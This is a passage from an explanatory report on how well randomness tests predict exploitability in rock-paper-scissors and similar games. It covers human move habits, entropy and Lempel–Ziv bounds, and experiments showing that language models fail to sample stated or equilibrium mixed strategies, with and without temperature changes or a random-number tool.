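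That "AI" was made with genetic programming and was not a language model or a reinforcement-learning agent. Genetic programming creates many small programs, keeps the ones that do a task best, and combines or alters them to make the next generation. Komai and colleagues used it to infer strategies from people's sequences. They built the programs from arithmetic, functions for the program's own hand and the opponent's hand, and branches for each of the three moves. The comparison therefore gives some evidence of how well a short evolved rule reproduces human play, but very little about how random today's AI agents are.

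The measures distinguished the human sequences from both of the other kinds. This fits the corrected comparison, in which people are slightly but consistently more patterned than chance, though it may seem to contradict Wong and colleagues' conclusion. Such a difference is much easier to detect across 500 people than in one person's 50 moves. A random sequence of that length has only about 15 to 20 phrases, depending on the Lempel–Ziv procedure, so one phrase more or less changes the score by 5 to 7%.

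Neither measure identifies the habit behind a low or high score. To find it, researchers have to look at what people do after particular moves and results.

### Habits after winning and losing

NPR Illinois (2014) reported on a tournament at Zhejiang University in China, where 360 students in groups of six each played 300 rounds against members of their own group. The organisers paid them for every win. Overall, the students chose each move about a third of the time, so a count of their moves would have looked random. But winners tended to repeat the move that had just won, and losers tended to go to the next move in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, such as from Rock to Paper.

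Dyson and colleagues found the opposite, that people who lost with Rock tended to play Scissors. Both habits make some sense, because a player who loses with Rock has just seen Paper win. Playing Paper copies the winner, while playing Scissors would beat the winner if they repeated their move. An opponent who expects the wrong habit does worse than one who expects nothing. For example, if you win with Paper and then play Rock because you expect Scissors, you lose to everybody who copies your Paper.

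Individual players also differ. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, had people play 100 rounds against each other online, and analysed 45 pairs. They tested whether each player's choice to stay, move up or move down depended on the result of the previous round, and found that it did for 36 of the 90 players. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only four or five such players, so the habit is real. The other 54 may have had it too, but too weakly to detect in 100 rounds.

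Even among those 36 players, some did the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift, changing after wins and staying after losses. Averaging the players together would make both habits look weaker than they are. An opponent who finds out which habit a player has can exploit it.

The players seem to have exploited each other very little. On average, the two members of a pair finished 7.5 wins apart, while two people playing completely at random for 100 rounds would finish about 6.5 wins apart by luck.

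Zhang and colleagues found another fault when they changed the payoffs. A tie gave each player 2 points and most wins gave 3 points to the winner and 1 to the loser, but Rock beating Scissors gave 4 and 0. The equilibrium in this version is to play Paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The players, who had to learn the payoffs as they played, still used the three moves about equally often. An opponent can exploit a player who chooses evenly in this game. Always playing Rock earns the opponent an average of 7/3 points a round, whereas equilibrium play would hold any opponent to an average of 2. The usual measures of randomness would miss this weakness because they give their best scores to players who choose evenly.

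In a second experiment, 196 people each played 100 rounds against one of two programs whose next move depended on the last result. One program repeated its move 80% of the time after a loss and moved down, to the move that its last one beat, 80% of the time after a win. The other mostly repeated its move after a win and moved up, to the move that beats its last one, after a loss. Both chose at random after a tie. A player who knew a program's rules could have finished about 60 wins ahead of it.

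People finished 19 wins ahead of the first program and 5 ahead of the second. Against the first, they mainly learned to keep playing a move that had just won, which works because the program usually repeats a losing move. They had much more trouble predicting which move a program would switch to. Most players noticed enough to win more often than they lost, but they missed most of the available points.

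### Which habits can people hide?

People can have a habit against one opponent and drop it when another starts to exploit it. A record of moves won't show whether they would. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds against another person. They found strong evidence that players exploited each other, but the moves still contained regularities that a better opponent could have used. (In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, the same researchers describe an experiment of this kind with 116 people in 58 fixed pairs.)

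In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul built eight predictors, programs that each used a different one of these regularities to predict a player's next move from the previous rounds. Each predictor then played the move that would beat the one it predicted. They analysed the results of 192 students, who each played 300 rounds against one of the predictors without knowing anything about its strategy.

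The predictors needed different amounts of memory. The two simplest kept three counts, such as how often the player had stayed, moved up or moved down. Three others kept nine, for example by counting those changes separately after wins, ties and losses. The last three kept 27, to track combinations such as the player's previous two moves.

| Counts kept | What the predictors tracked | Who won on average |
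|---|---|---|
| 3 | Changes relative to the player's own last move | Player |
| 3 | Changes relative to the opponent's last move | Player |
| 9 | Changes, separately for each of the player's last moves | Neither |
| 9 | Changes, separately for each of the opponent's last moves | Player |
| 9 | Changes, separately for each result | Neither |
| 27 | Moves after each combination of both players' last moves | Predictor |
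| 27 | Moves after each pair of the player's own last two moves | Predictor |
| 27 | Changes after each combination of last change and result | Predictor |

Of the 47 players, 39 beat the two simplest predictors. Hiding their patterns would only have let them tie, so they must have learned to predict the predictors. They could do this because each predictor followed a fixed rule. A player could build up a habit on purpose, work out what the program would predict next, and then play something else.

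The predictor that tracked changes after each result could exploit win-stay, lose-shift, but on average it broke even. Finding a familiar bias in someone's moves is therefore not enough to show that a program built to exploit that bias will beat them. Players may still have lost points through the habit and won them back by outguessing the program.

The most complex predictors did better. Only 8 of 46 players finished level or ahead against the two most successful. On average, the eight predictors finished between about 50 wins behind the player and about 50 ahead, so the best gained around 0.17 points a round. Players may be even more exploitable than this suggests, because the predictors always tried to beat the most likely move without checking whether another move would lose less often when the guess was wrong.

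Brockbank and Vul argue that people struggle to recognise and change patterns that take more memory to track. A questionnaire afterwards gave no evidence that players facing the harder predictors had tried any less. Another possible explanation for the complex predictors' wins is that they could detect more of the players' habits, since a larger table can contain the information in a smaller one. A program that records both players' last moves, for example, also has the last result, and can detect any habit that depends on it. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiment can't separate them.

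The patterns that people showed most strongly against each other were also the ones that the predictors exploited most, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight patterns. Part of this strong correlation could be an artefact. The earlier estimates of how much an ideal opponent could have gained from each pattern ranged from about 40 to 90 wins in 300 rounds. These may be too high, especially for the complex patterns, because even a random player appears exploitable if an opponent picks the best replies with hindsight from the same 300 rounds. By a rough calculation, the apparent gain against a random player would be about 15 wins with three counts, 25 with nine and 44 with 27. The predictors' actual wins don't have this problem, because each program had to commit to a move before it received the player's.

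People run into a similar limit when they try to exploit an opponent. According to *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, which models data from a later experiment by Brockbank and Vul, people readily exploit an opponent who, for example, always plays Rock after Paper, but struggle to detect more complex dependencies. Even so, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) notes that people in games of this kind often try to outwit their opponents instead of playing at random. Wong and colleagues suggest that this tendency might also explain why their Aware group did no better. Perhaps the players could not stop trying to guess the computer's next move, even after the experimenters told them that playing randomly was the way to win.

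## Does passing the tests mean a player is safe?

The players in Wong and colleagues' experiment came within a few per cent of a random generator's complexity and still lost about 0.12 points a round. To conclude from random-looking moves that nobody can exploit a player, a researcher has to make four assumptions, any of which can be false even when the player passes the tests. These are that the tests would have detected any pattern in the moves, that the player's own moves contain everything an opponent could use, that the player would behave the same way against other opponents, and that the game rewards even, patternless play.

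### Moves that depend on the opponent

A player might always play the move that beats the opponent's last one. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player's moves are random too (provided the first one is), because each of the opponent's three possible moves leads to a different reply. A test that wrongly flags 5% of random sequences will flag this player in 5% of matches, however long the matches are. A better test of the player's moves alone wouldn't help, because they contain no pattern.

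An opponent who knows the rule wins every round after the first. After playing Rock, the opponent expects Paper and plays Scissors. The opponent then expects Rock and plays Paper, then expects Scissors and plays Rock. In Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark, a program with this rule lost 997 points in 1,000 rounds to the program that did best against it.

While the player is losing, it repeats the sequence Paper, Rock, Scissors. LZ76 would divide 300 of these moves into 4 phrases, compared with about 60 in a match against a random opponent, although the player follows the same rule in both matches. A complexity score therefore depends on both players, and a researcher who tests an agent only against a random opponent would miss this fault.

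The obvious remedy is to include the opponent's moves, as conditional entropy can. Lempel–Ziv complexity also has conditional versions. Merhav (2026), in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*, uses one based on LZ78, which measures the compressed length of one sequence when a second is already available. For the player who beats the opponent's last move, this length per move falls towards zero as the match gets longer. Merhav proves that when the conditional length per symbol is high, any program with a fixed amount of memory that reconstructs the first sequence from the second must make errors at some minimum rate. The theorem is about noisy communication, and the program receives only the second sequence. An opponent in a game also sees the player's past moves, so the theorem would need extending before it could limit the player's losses.

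Even these measures can miss a habit if the situation that triggers it rarely comes up. Suppose a player chooses at random except when the opponent has just played Rock five times in a row, in which case it always plays Paper. Against a random opponent, this happens about once in 243 rounds, so a 300-round match contains about one example, far too few for any statistic. An opponent who knows the habit can play Rock five times, breaking even on average, then win with Scissors and start again. This gains an average of one point every six rounds, or about 0.17 per round.

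### Sequences that follow a hidden rule

A player can also ignore the opponent and follow a fixed list of moves, such as a De Bruijn sequence of order 4. This is a loop of 81 moves in which every possible block of four moves occurs exactly once, counting blocks that wrap from the end of the loop to its start. Each pass through the loop therefore contains every move 27 times, every pair 9 times and every triple 3 times.

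Several tests never detect this player's pattern. Single-move entropy is at its maximum, and so is the conditional entropy given the player's last one, two or three moves. Mean run length is exactly 1.5. Determinism, with a minimum line length of 2, stays close to its value for random play, because it depends only on how often blocks of up to three moves occur.

The result for Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on the procedure. For the De Bruijn sequence that comes first in numerical order when the three moves are written as 0, 1 and 2, LZ76 divides the first pass into 21 phrases, about as many as for a random sequence of that length. After that it can copy from 81 places back, so a single phrase covers the rest of the match. The count after 300 moves is 22, compared with about 60 for a random sequence. LZ78 gives 85 phrases for the same 300 moves, slightly more than is typical for random play.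 Its phrases are still at most six moves long by then, too short for the 81-move repeat to lower the count.

Other tests easily detect the player once the loop repeats. Every move matches the one 81 places earlier, while random moves would match a third of the time, and only 81 of the 243 possible blocks of five ever occur. The player is detectable even before the repetition is under way, because its moves cover the possible blocks too evenly. A random sequence of 84 moves misses about 30 of the 81 possible blocks of four, and this player misses none. An opponent can predict the player without any of these tests by looking up what followed the player's last four moves the previous time they occurred. From round 86 onward, this gives the right answer every time.

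A player could read its moves from the digits of pi, playing Rock for 1 to 3, Paper for 4 to 6 and Scissors for 7 to 9, and skipping zeros. Its first moves would be Rock, Rock, Paper, Rock, Paper, Scissors. An opponent who recognised the digits would win every round from then on. But the tests count things like frequencies, gaps and repeats, which may not reveal the calculation that produces pi. A researcher could add a test that compares the moves with pi, but the player could switch to the square root of 2 or start from the millionth digit. No program in Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark won more than 81 points in 1,000 rounds from its pi player, although a program with the digits stored would have won all 1,000.

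Whether such a sequence is predictable depends on the predictor. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) points out that a program that generates the digits of pi can predict them perfectly, but a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, can't. Leshem's *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves that there is a binary sequence on which every finite-state predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while a more powerful program makes no errors. Complexity measures can miss patterns in the same way. A very short program can write out all the binary words in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), but the resulting sequence has the highest possible finite-state complexity. Lempel–Ziv complexity estimates how well finite-state machines can compress a sequence, so it can miss such patterns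 too.

Ordinary computer randomness is in much the same position as pi. The discussion thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) describes a program called Nostradamus, which Tim Dierks submitted to a rock-paper-scissors programming competition. Nostradamus had reverse-engineered the standard random() function, and it scored 100% against "Random (Optimal)", the program that was supposed to play the equilibrium strategy. That program was safe only as long as its opponents couldn't reconstruct the generator. Billings, the organiser, kept Nostradamus out of the official event.

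Kim and colleagues cite Yao's next-bit theorem, which links passing tests to being unpredictable. If no efficient test can distinguish a generator's output from random bits, then no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. A program that could would itself be such a test, because counting its correct guesses would distinguish the output from random bits. But the theorem requires a generator to pass every efficient test, and a researcher can run perhaps a dozen tests on one finite sequence.

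### When the safe strategy is uneven

A player can also fail the tests and be safe. Suppose a hider chooses Left or Right and a seeker guesses which. The seeker wins 7 points from the hider for correctly guessing Left, 1 point for correctly guessing Right, and nothing for a wrong guess. If the hider chooses Left with probability p, the seeker earns an average of 7p points by guessing Left and 1 − p by guessing Right. Both guesses earn 7/8 of a point when p is 1/8. At any other p, one of them earns more, so the hider's equilibrium strategy is to choose Left one time in eight.

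This hider's moves have an entropy of 0.54 bits out of a possible 1, and they compress well. A seeker who always guesses Right is right 87.5% of the time but earns only the value of the game. A hider who tosses a fair coin has the highest possible entropy and would pass the usual tests, but would lose 3.5 points a round to a seeker who always guesses Left. This hider's exploitability is 2.625 points a round.

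The order of the moves still matters. A hider might choose Left one time in eight overall but never twice in a row. After a Left, the next move is always Right, so the seeker can guess Right and earn 1 point. After a Right, the chance of Left is 1/7, so guessing Left earns 7 × 1/7 = 1 point on average. The seeker now earns 1 point a round instead of 7/8. To detect a fault like this, the researcher has to work out the equilibrium first, then simulate the reference sequences with the equilibrium probabilities instead of equal ones.

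### What entropy says about correct guesses

The tests do carry some information about predictability, and several theorems make the connection exact. The best known is Fano's inequality. Let H be the entropy of a move that has M possible values, and e the error rate of the best possible guess. Then

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

To understand this, suppose you tell someone the move in two steps. First you say whether the best guess was right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it was wrong, you say which of the other M − 1 moves was played, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The two steps identify the move, so they can't take fewer bits than its entropy.

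With three moves, the right-hand side is h(e) + e. An entropy of 1.5 bits is about 95% of the maximum, but an opponent's error rate can still be as low as 50%, because h(0.5) + 0.5 = 1.5. A player reaches this limit by choosing Rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. An opponent who always guesses Rock is then right 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Fano's inequality sets an upper limit on how often an opponent's best guesses can be correct at a given entropy. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) adds a lower limit. With three moves and a conditional entropy of 1.5 bits, the limits are about 36% and 50%, so a player with that entropy could be anywhere from barely more predictable than chance to predictable half the time.

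Researchers in other fields use compression to estimate how accurately a sequence can be predicted. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a method that Song and colleagues introduced for records of people's movements. It estimates the entropy of a sequence with a Lempel–Ziv procedure, then solves Fano's inequality for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from that sequence. The result depends on which history goes into the estimate. For the player who beats a random opponent's last move, the method would give a limit of about 33% from the player's own sequence, but the opponent can predict every move because they know their own last move.

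These results treat moves as random draws, but Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, assume nothing about where a sequence comes from. They prove that a single program can predict any binary sequence with the same long-run error rate as the best finite-state predictor for that sequence, without knowing in advance which predictor that is.

One version of the program uses LZ78 phrases. Before each symbol, it looks at the part of the current phrase it has already read and guesses the symbol that has usually come next at that point. If the two counts are close, it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the counts. This precaution matters because a predictor that always guesses the more common symbol so far, and tosses a coin when the counts are tied, would be wrong 75% of the time on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, which anyone can predict.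 A predictor's failure to beat a player may therefore reflect a weakness in the predictor.

Even with this guarantee, Lempel–Ziv complexity is an imperfect guide to predictability, because Feder and colleagues also prove that equally compressible sequences can differ in how predictable they are. If a binary sequence compresses to ρ bits per symbol, the lowest achievable error rate lies between h⁻¹(ρ) (the error rate, up to one half, whose h is ρ) and ρ/2. For a sequence that compresses to half its length, the rate is 25% if half the symbols are perfectly predictable and the rest are like coin tosses, and 11% if every symbol is equally easy to guess. The two limits meet only when finite-state machines can't compress the sequence at all, in which case they can't predict it either, or when they can compress it to almost nothing, in which case it is perfectly predictable.

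The guarantee is also about the very long run. For the LZ78 version, the bound's allowance for extra errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the sequence length, so going from 300 symbols to a million reduces it by only about a third.

### From correct guesses to points

An opponent wants points, and correct guesses translate into points at different rates. Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, extend the theory to performance measures that add up over time, which include points in a game. For rock-paper-scissors the arithmetic is simple enough to do directly. All the players below have a conditional entropy of about 1.5 bits given their own past moves:

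| Player | Best guess is right | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 50%, Paper 25%, Scissors 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Rock 47%, Paper 33%, Scissors 20% | 47% | 0.27 |
| Rock 47%, Scissors 33%, Paper 20% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Random, but chooses between only two moves in one round out of 7 | 36% | 0.07 |
| Random, but certain to play a particular move in one round out of 19 | 37% | 0.05 |

In the last two rows, the opponent can work out from the player's past moves when the exceptional rounds come and which moves are possible in them. The second and third players use the same three percentages, but the second loses about twice as much because it rarely plays Scissors, the only move that beats the opponent's Paper.

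Comparing entropy and loss over every possible mix gives general limits. Let δ be the gap between 1.585 bits and the player's conditional entropy, for a player whose probabilities depend only on its own past moves. Then

δ/2 ≤ exploitability ≤ √δ

At 1.5 bits, the gap δ is 0.085 bits, so the player's exploitability must be between about 0.04 and 0.29 points a round. A player who chooses Rock two thirds of the time and Scissors one third has a larger gap, 2/3 of a bit, and an exploitability of 1/3 of a point a round, which is exactly the lower limit for that gap.

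Because the upper limit on the loss depends on the square root of the gap, even a tiny gap can allow a steady loss. To guarantee a loss below 0.01, a researcher would have to show that the gap is smaller than 0.0001 bits, and a match of a few hundred rounds is too short to show that.

### Why failing says more than passing

The lower limit makes a bad score informative. If a record of 300 moves compresses well enough to show a clear gap of 0.25 bits per move, an opponent who knows the pattern can win at least 0.125 points a round for as long as the player keeps following it. Random play is unlikely to produce such a record. Writing down 300 random moves takes about 475 bits, and because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, a compression program can save 20 bits or more on at most about one random sequence in a million. A gap of 0.25 bits per move saves 75 bits over 300 moves.

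Whether a pattern makes a player exploitable depends on the payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player with any real pattern loses points to an opponent who knows it, but in the hiding game the safe player produces a compressible sequence. A pattern also doesn't show that the player was losing when the researcher recorded it, since repetitive moves beat Wong and colleagues' cycling computer.

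A good score does not similarly show that a player is safe. Reporting that a test found nothing is useful only alongside what the test could have found at that length and against that opponent. At 192 moves, Wong and colleagues' random band extends to 2.7% below the average. If complexity were exactly proportional to entropy, a player at the bottom of that band would have an entropy gap of about 0.043 bits, enough to lose up to 0.2 points a round. But complexity tracks entropy poorly in short sequences. For example, the De Bruijn player still scores above the typical random count on LZ78 after repeating itself for more than 200 rounds.

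## Can a language model choose at random, and does temperature help?

A language model draws every token at random, but when researchers ask models to choose at random, the probabilities are usually very uneven. A draw from very uneven probabilities is nearly as predictable as a fixed choice, so drawing tokens at random does not by itself make a model good at playing mixed strategies.

### How a model draws a move

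Suppose a model has to reply with a single token: Rock, Paper or Scissors. It gives each token x a score s(x), known as a logit. The software that runs the model divides every score by the temperature T, converts the results into probabilities and samples one token:

P(x) = exp(s(x)/T) / Σ_y exp(s(y)/T)

This example uses scores of 2 for Rock, 1 for Paper and 0 for Scissors, and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The last column shows what an opponent would win by always playing Paper, the best response at all three temperatures.

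| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.32 |

Raising the temperature moves the mix towards equal odds, whatever mix the player needs. Equal odds are right in rock-paper-scissors, so a higher temperature helps there, but slowly. With these scores, cutting the loss to 0.05 points a round would take a temperature of about 13. In other games, a higher temperature can make the mix too even. The hider who should choose Left one time in eight does so only if the gap between the two scores is 1.95 times the temperature, and raising the temperature further makes Left too common. Temperature also can't change which move is most likely.

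High temperatures damage the rest of the output too, because they make thousands of irrelevant tokens more likely. Foster ran three openly available models at a range of temperatures and dropped any setting at which fewer than 95% of replies were valid. One model fell below 95% at a temperature of 1.25, another at 1.5 and the third at 2.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes where the randomness comes in. If r stands for the reasoning text, the probability that an opponent faces is

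P(x | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) · P(x | h, r)

By the time the model writes "Therefore, I choose", its reasoning has usually determined the move, so the probability of each move at that point is close to 0 or 1. The move then varies between attempts only if the reasoning reaches different conclusions. Temperature changes the wording of the reasoning, but differently worded arguments can easily lead to the same move.

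### Fresh queries and continuing games

Most experiments on this question send a model the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation. The replies are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and their order carries no information. The Lempel–Ziv complexity of 300 such replies strung together would reflect only how unevenly the model chooses among the options, and shuffling the replies would change it only by chance.

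In a continuing game, the prompt contains the earlier rounds, so the model's probabilities can change with every move, and a sequence test can detect links between moves. A model that mixes perfectly over fresh queries could still follow a rigid pattern when the prompt includes the history, and tests using only fresh queries would miss it.

Some researchers instead ask for a whole sequence in a single reply. Each choice can then depend on the earlier ones, and a sequence test can detect this dependence. The test cannot detect a habit of reacting to another player, because there is no opponent.

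### Following stated odds

The simplest test is to give the model the probabilities to use. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it answered "1" in 2 calls out of 100. All eight models showed roughly the same pattern, nearly always answering "0" when the requested probability was below 50% and "1" when it was above.

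The switch even overrode strong preferences for particular words. When asked to choose "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" about 98% of the time. When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of "sun" to 49% and listed it first, the model never chose it.

Foster found the same failure in six newer models: the openly available Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, plus Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt told the model to choose a named letter with a probability between 1% and 99%, and the other letter otherwise. When the odds were unequal and the models reasoned first, four of the six always chose the more likely letter. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

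Reasoning made at least one model worse. Qwen3.8 missed the requested probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 with reasoning. At even odds, Gemini's choices varied with the order of the letters in the prompt. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when that letter was listed first and 67% when it came second, a difference hidden by the overall average of 51%.

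The models do understand the odds. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, five target distributions. When they drew one answer per call, an average of 52% of the probability was in the wrong place. When they asked the model to write the probabilities down and had ordinary software do the sampling, this fell to 3%. (They also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes the failure worse.)

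Giving the model a correct sampling method didn't help much. Jang and colleagues told it to imagine a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the option whose range contained that number. For a 70/30 split, any number below 0.7 means the first option. The model's numbers averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it picked the first option every time. It also favored particular numbers when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

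### Choosing the odds in a game

In a game, a model first has to work out which mix of moves is safe. Foster tested this with asymmetric matching pennies, in which the Row player wants to match and the Column player wants to mismatch. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's first, where k was 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
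| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix of choices gives the other player the same average prize from either option. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time however large k is. Column should play Left with probability 1/k, because Top and Bottom then both earn Row an average of 2 − 1/k. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change only Column's behaviour.

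The models did nearly the opposite in Row's position. With reasoning, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when k was 8. People behaved similarly in the earlier experiment from which Foster took the game, where 96% chose Top. As Column, most of the models played Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed when it rose to 8. Making all the prizes ten times larger had little effect.

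In many replies, the model computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. Foster read a sample of 68 replies and found this in all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. In several replies as Column, the model chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, but a player who always picks the most probable action is no longer playing a mixed strategy.

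Foster wrote each problem in 12 versions, varying the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. This exposed predictability that overall frequencies would have hidden. When k was 2, Gemma 4 in Row's position chose Top in exactly half of its 1,440 replies, because it always chose the action listed first, which was Top in half the prompts. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move.

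Labels also affected the models' choices, mainly when they answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W, and Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often when its label was J than when it was F. An auditor who used only one wording could easily mistake a letter preference for a strategy.

### What temperature changed

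Foster varied the temperature only for immediate answers from the three openly available models. The table compares the lowest temperature with the highest one that produced enough valid replies. The third and fourth columns cover the game, and a prompt counts as "nearly fixed" if at least 95% of the replies to it gave the same action. The last column gives the average error, in percentage points, when the prompt stated the odds.

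| Model | Temperature | Average share of the less common action | Nearly fixed prompts, out of 216 | Error against stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 | 18.0 |
| Nemotron | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 | 36.7 |
| Nemotron | 1 | 36.1% | 0 | 29.8 |

Higher temperatures made each prompt's answers more varied, a lot for Qwen3.8 and only a little for Gemma 4, but did not correct the proportions. With unequal stated odds, Qwen3.8 at its highest temperature chose the less likely letter 19.8% of the time, close to the 17.3% that following the instructions would give. But its average error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 expected from chance alone, because its answers varied too much at some odds and too little at others. In the game, Gemma 4's share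 of Left as Column at k = 8 rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the 12.5% it should have played.

Temperature often has little effect because the gaps between the model's scores are so large. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split, its two top scores differed by 14.75. At a temperature of 1, that gap makes the second option come up about once in 2.5 million calls. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service's maximum is 2. The temperature needed also varies with the request. A three-way split of 50, 30 and 20% produced a gap of 3.75, which would need a temperature of about 7 to put the first two options in the right ratio. For a 50/50 split with a gap of 9.21, no finite temperature would make the two options equally likely.

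Asking for the 70/30 split more than doubled the gap, from 6.5 to 14.75. The larger percentage apparently determined which answer the model gave. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the model switched to the other option and gave it every time.

There is less evidence on how temperature affects models that reason before answering. Yang and Zhang raised the temperature of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the default of 1 to the maximum of 2, and its answers still switched abruptly at 50%.

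### When a model sees its own choices

A model that can see its earlier choices could correct an uneven mix. Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds, with a record of its previous choices in the prompt. The comparison runs left out the record.

At even odds, the record did correct the frequencies. Luna's share of the named letter fell from 94% to 55%, and Gemma 4's from 74% to 50%. But five of the six models evened out their choices by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, while a fair coin would switch half the time. An opponent who always guessed a switch would have been right just as often. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched in only 41% of decisions and still chose the named letter 65% of the time.

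The totals were also far too regular. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin tosses would do this in about 12 of 48. When the prompt asked for the named letter one time in three, 44 of Gemma 4's sequences and 41 of Qwen3.8's included that letter exactly three times. Independent draws would produce only about 12 such sequences out of 48. These two models were making their totals fit the requested proportions, while the other four mostly went on choosing the more likely letter.

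When each query is fresh, a model chooses its options with the wrong frequencies, and there is no order to test. The same model may get the frequencies exactly right if it can see its earlier choices, but then choose in a predictable order. The decisions in Foster's tests involved no opponent and only two options, so they don't show what these models would do in rock-paper-scissors. If a model carried the habit over and never repeated a move, it could lose 0.5 points a round.

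Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction within single replies. When they asked for two decisions at once and set the probability of "1" just under 50%, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". With ten decisions per reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall frequency of "1"s came fairly close to the target, but the number of "1"s per reply again varied too little. At a requested 15%, most of the models they tested gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies. Independent draws would give exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time.

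Longer sequences contain enough of these habits to identify the model that wrote them. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, wanted a way for regulators to check whether a company is running the same system they audited. They created 237 configurations from 25 openly available models by varying the temperature, the standing instructions and the numerical precision. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". For each sequence they computed 57 statistics, 31 of them from the NIST tests, and trained a classifier on the results.

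The classifier picked the right configuration out of the 237 with 77% accuracy from 32 sequences and 60% from 8. Guessing would be right less than half a per cent of the time. The classifier was much worse at flagging configurations that were not in its training data, and flagged only 41% of them. Higher temperatures made configurations harder to recognise, but not impossible. With no standing instructions, the classifier recognised 97.7% of samples at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0.

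Richardeau and colleagues also counted how often the two symbols had similar probabilities, meaning that neither was more than twice as likely as the other. For most pairs of symbols, this happened in fewer than a quarter of the steps. In the rest, the probabilities largely determined the symbol before sampling. If the two symbols share nearly all the probability, someone who could see the probabilities would guess more than 62% of the symbols correctly for these pairs by always picking the likelier one.

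The pair 0 and 1 was an exception. Its two symbols were more often close in probability, and its sequences passed 74% of the NIST tests on average, compared with 46% for the other pairs. The classifier still identified configurations about as well from 0s and 1s (75.5%) as from other pairs (76.1%). Recognising a model is a different task from predicting its next move, but an opponent that knew which model it faced could exploit habits it had seen in other copies of that model.

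### Getting randomness from somewhere else

The most direct remedy is to have software make the random choice, as Jang and colleagues did by sampling from probabilities the model had written down. For rock-paper-scissors, a programmer could skip the model's probabilities and have the software choose among three equally likely moves. The player is then only as unpredictable as the random number generator, which an opponent may be able to reconstruct, as Nostradamus did.

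Foster let the models choose whether to call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and how to use the number. When the prompt stated the odds, they called the tool almost every time and used the number correctly. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

Results were worse in the game. To measure exploitability, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then checked how much that action earned against the other half. The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over all versions of the game.

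| Model | Used the tool when k was 4 or 8 | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
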